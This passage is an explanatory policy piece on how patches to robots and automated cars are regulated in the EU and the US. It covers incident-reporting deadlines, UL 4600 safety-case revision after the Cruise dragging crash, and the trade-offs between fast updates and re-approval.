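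Robot vacuum cleaners and many other household appliances fall under different EU laws. The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024 where those laws leave a gap. It also makes a business that substantially modifies a product responsible for that product, but a modification can count as substantial even if it doesn't call for new guards.

The United States has no equivalent for workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots and does not approve them or their patches. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone, and must follow rules on guarding machines and isolating them from power during maintenance. The employer therefore decides whether a patched robot may restart, often relying only on the maker's assurance. If the robot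 then hurts someone, OSHA can investigate and fine the employer.

### Vehicle updates and incident reports

Under UN Regulation 156, regulators approve a vehicle maker's procedure for updating software. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it.

The maker must keep a record of the software on each vehicle and check before every update whether it affects anything that regulators approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The maker can release other updates without asking. The weak point in this process is that it relies on the maker's own judgement about what an update affects. The maker must also make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle safe or restores the previous version.

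Regulators can check a fix afterwards only if they hear about the failures. The main duties to report incidents are:

| Robot | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car in the United States | The company, to NHTSA | Five days for the more serious crashes |
| Workplace robot in the United States | The employer, to OSHA | Eight hours after learning of a death; 24 hours for a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye |
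| Consumer robot in the United States | The maker, importer or seller, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours after learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard |
| Consumer robot in the EU | The maker, to national authorities | Without undue delay after learning of an accident |

The deadline for cars comes from the June 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order. California's rules keep the same requirements in force in the state even if NHTSA withdraws the order. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit into possible delays in Tesla's crash reports, which Tesla attributed to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

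An injury or a crash triggers most of these duties. If a robot rolled out of an American warehouse into the street and hurt nobody, the employer would probably not have to report the escape to OSHA, although engineers would learn as much from it as from an accident.

### Revising the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover, and a company following it should keep its safety case up to date. Koopman, who criticised Cruise's response to its crash, led the original drafting. The standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a set threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, a claim in the safety case may be false.

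An incident is often proof that a claim was false. Cruise's safety case might, for example, have claimed that a car would always reach a safe state after a collision, on the assumption that its software could tell what it had hit. A revision after the dragging accident would go roughly like this:

1. Mark the claim as disproved, and identify the assumption that failed.
2. Find every other claim that relies on the same assumption, such as one about when a car may pull away from a kerb.
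3. Change the software, or narrow the claim to conditions in which it still holds.
4. Replace the old evidence with tests of the new software, including tests in which part of a person is hidden from the sensors.
5. Add an indicator, such as the number of times a car moves after hitting something it cannot identify, with a threshold of zero.
6. Have someone independent check the new argument.

A patch alone would omit the second step, because a company could fix the collision software without asking where else it had relied on the same sensors. The third step is the easiest to abuse, because a company can rewrite a claim to fit what its robot already does.

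California's 2026 rules require a safety case from companies that apply to deploy driverless cars or to expand where and when the cars drive. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it. A patch that leaves the permitted roads and conditions unchanged does not appear to require a new safety case. It would be reasonable to require one whenever a company asks the DMV to lift a restriction.

### Fast updates or re-approval

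Supporters of fast updates argue that each day of review is another day with the old fault in place. In the staged release example, the old fault causes about two failures a day across an invented fleet of 1,000 robots. If those robots keep working during a 60-day review, they will have about 120 failures.

Now suppose the company releases the patch at once. Suppose also that the patch has a 15 per cent chance of being bad, near the bottom of the range that Yin and colleagues found for operating system fixes, and that a bad one causes ten failures a day. If staff would roll back a bad patch within two days, the expected number of failures before the rollback is at most three (0.15 × 20). If nobody would notice for 60 days, it is 90. Fast release therefore works well when failures are frequent and obvious. It is much riskier when they are rare or hidden, because monitoring won't detect them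 quickly.

The case for re-approval is stronger if the robots stop work, or avoid the conditions that caused the failure, until the review ends. Even then, the delay can lead to more deaths if the robots are safer than whatever replaces them, as Waymo says of its cars. Companies also have less reason to report a fault if the report will ground their fleet for months.

A sensible compromise lets companies restrict their robots immediately and release urgent patches without permission, but requires approval before the robots return to the conditions in which they failed. California's rules come close to this. The compromise works less well for patches that make a robot more cautious, because extra caution can cause collisions in conditions where the robot had none before. Such a patch still needs a staged release, even if no regulator has to approve it.
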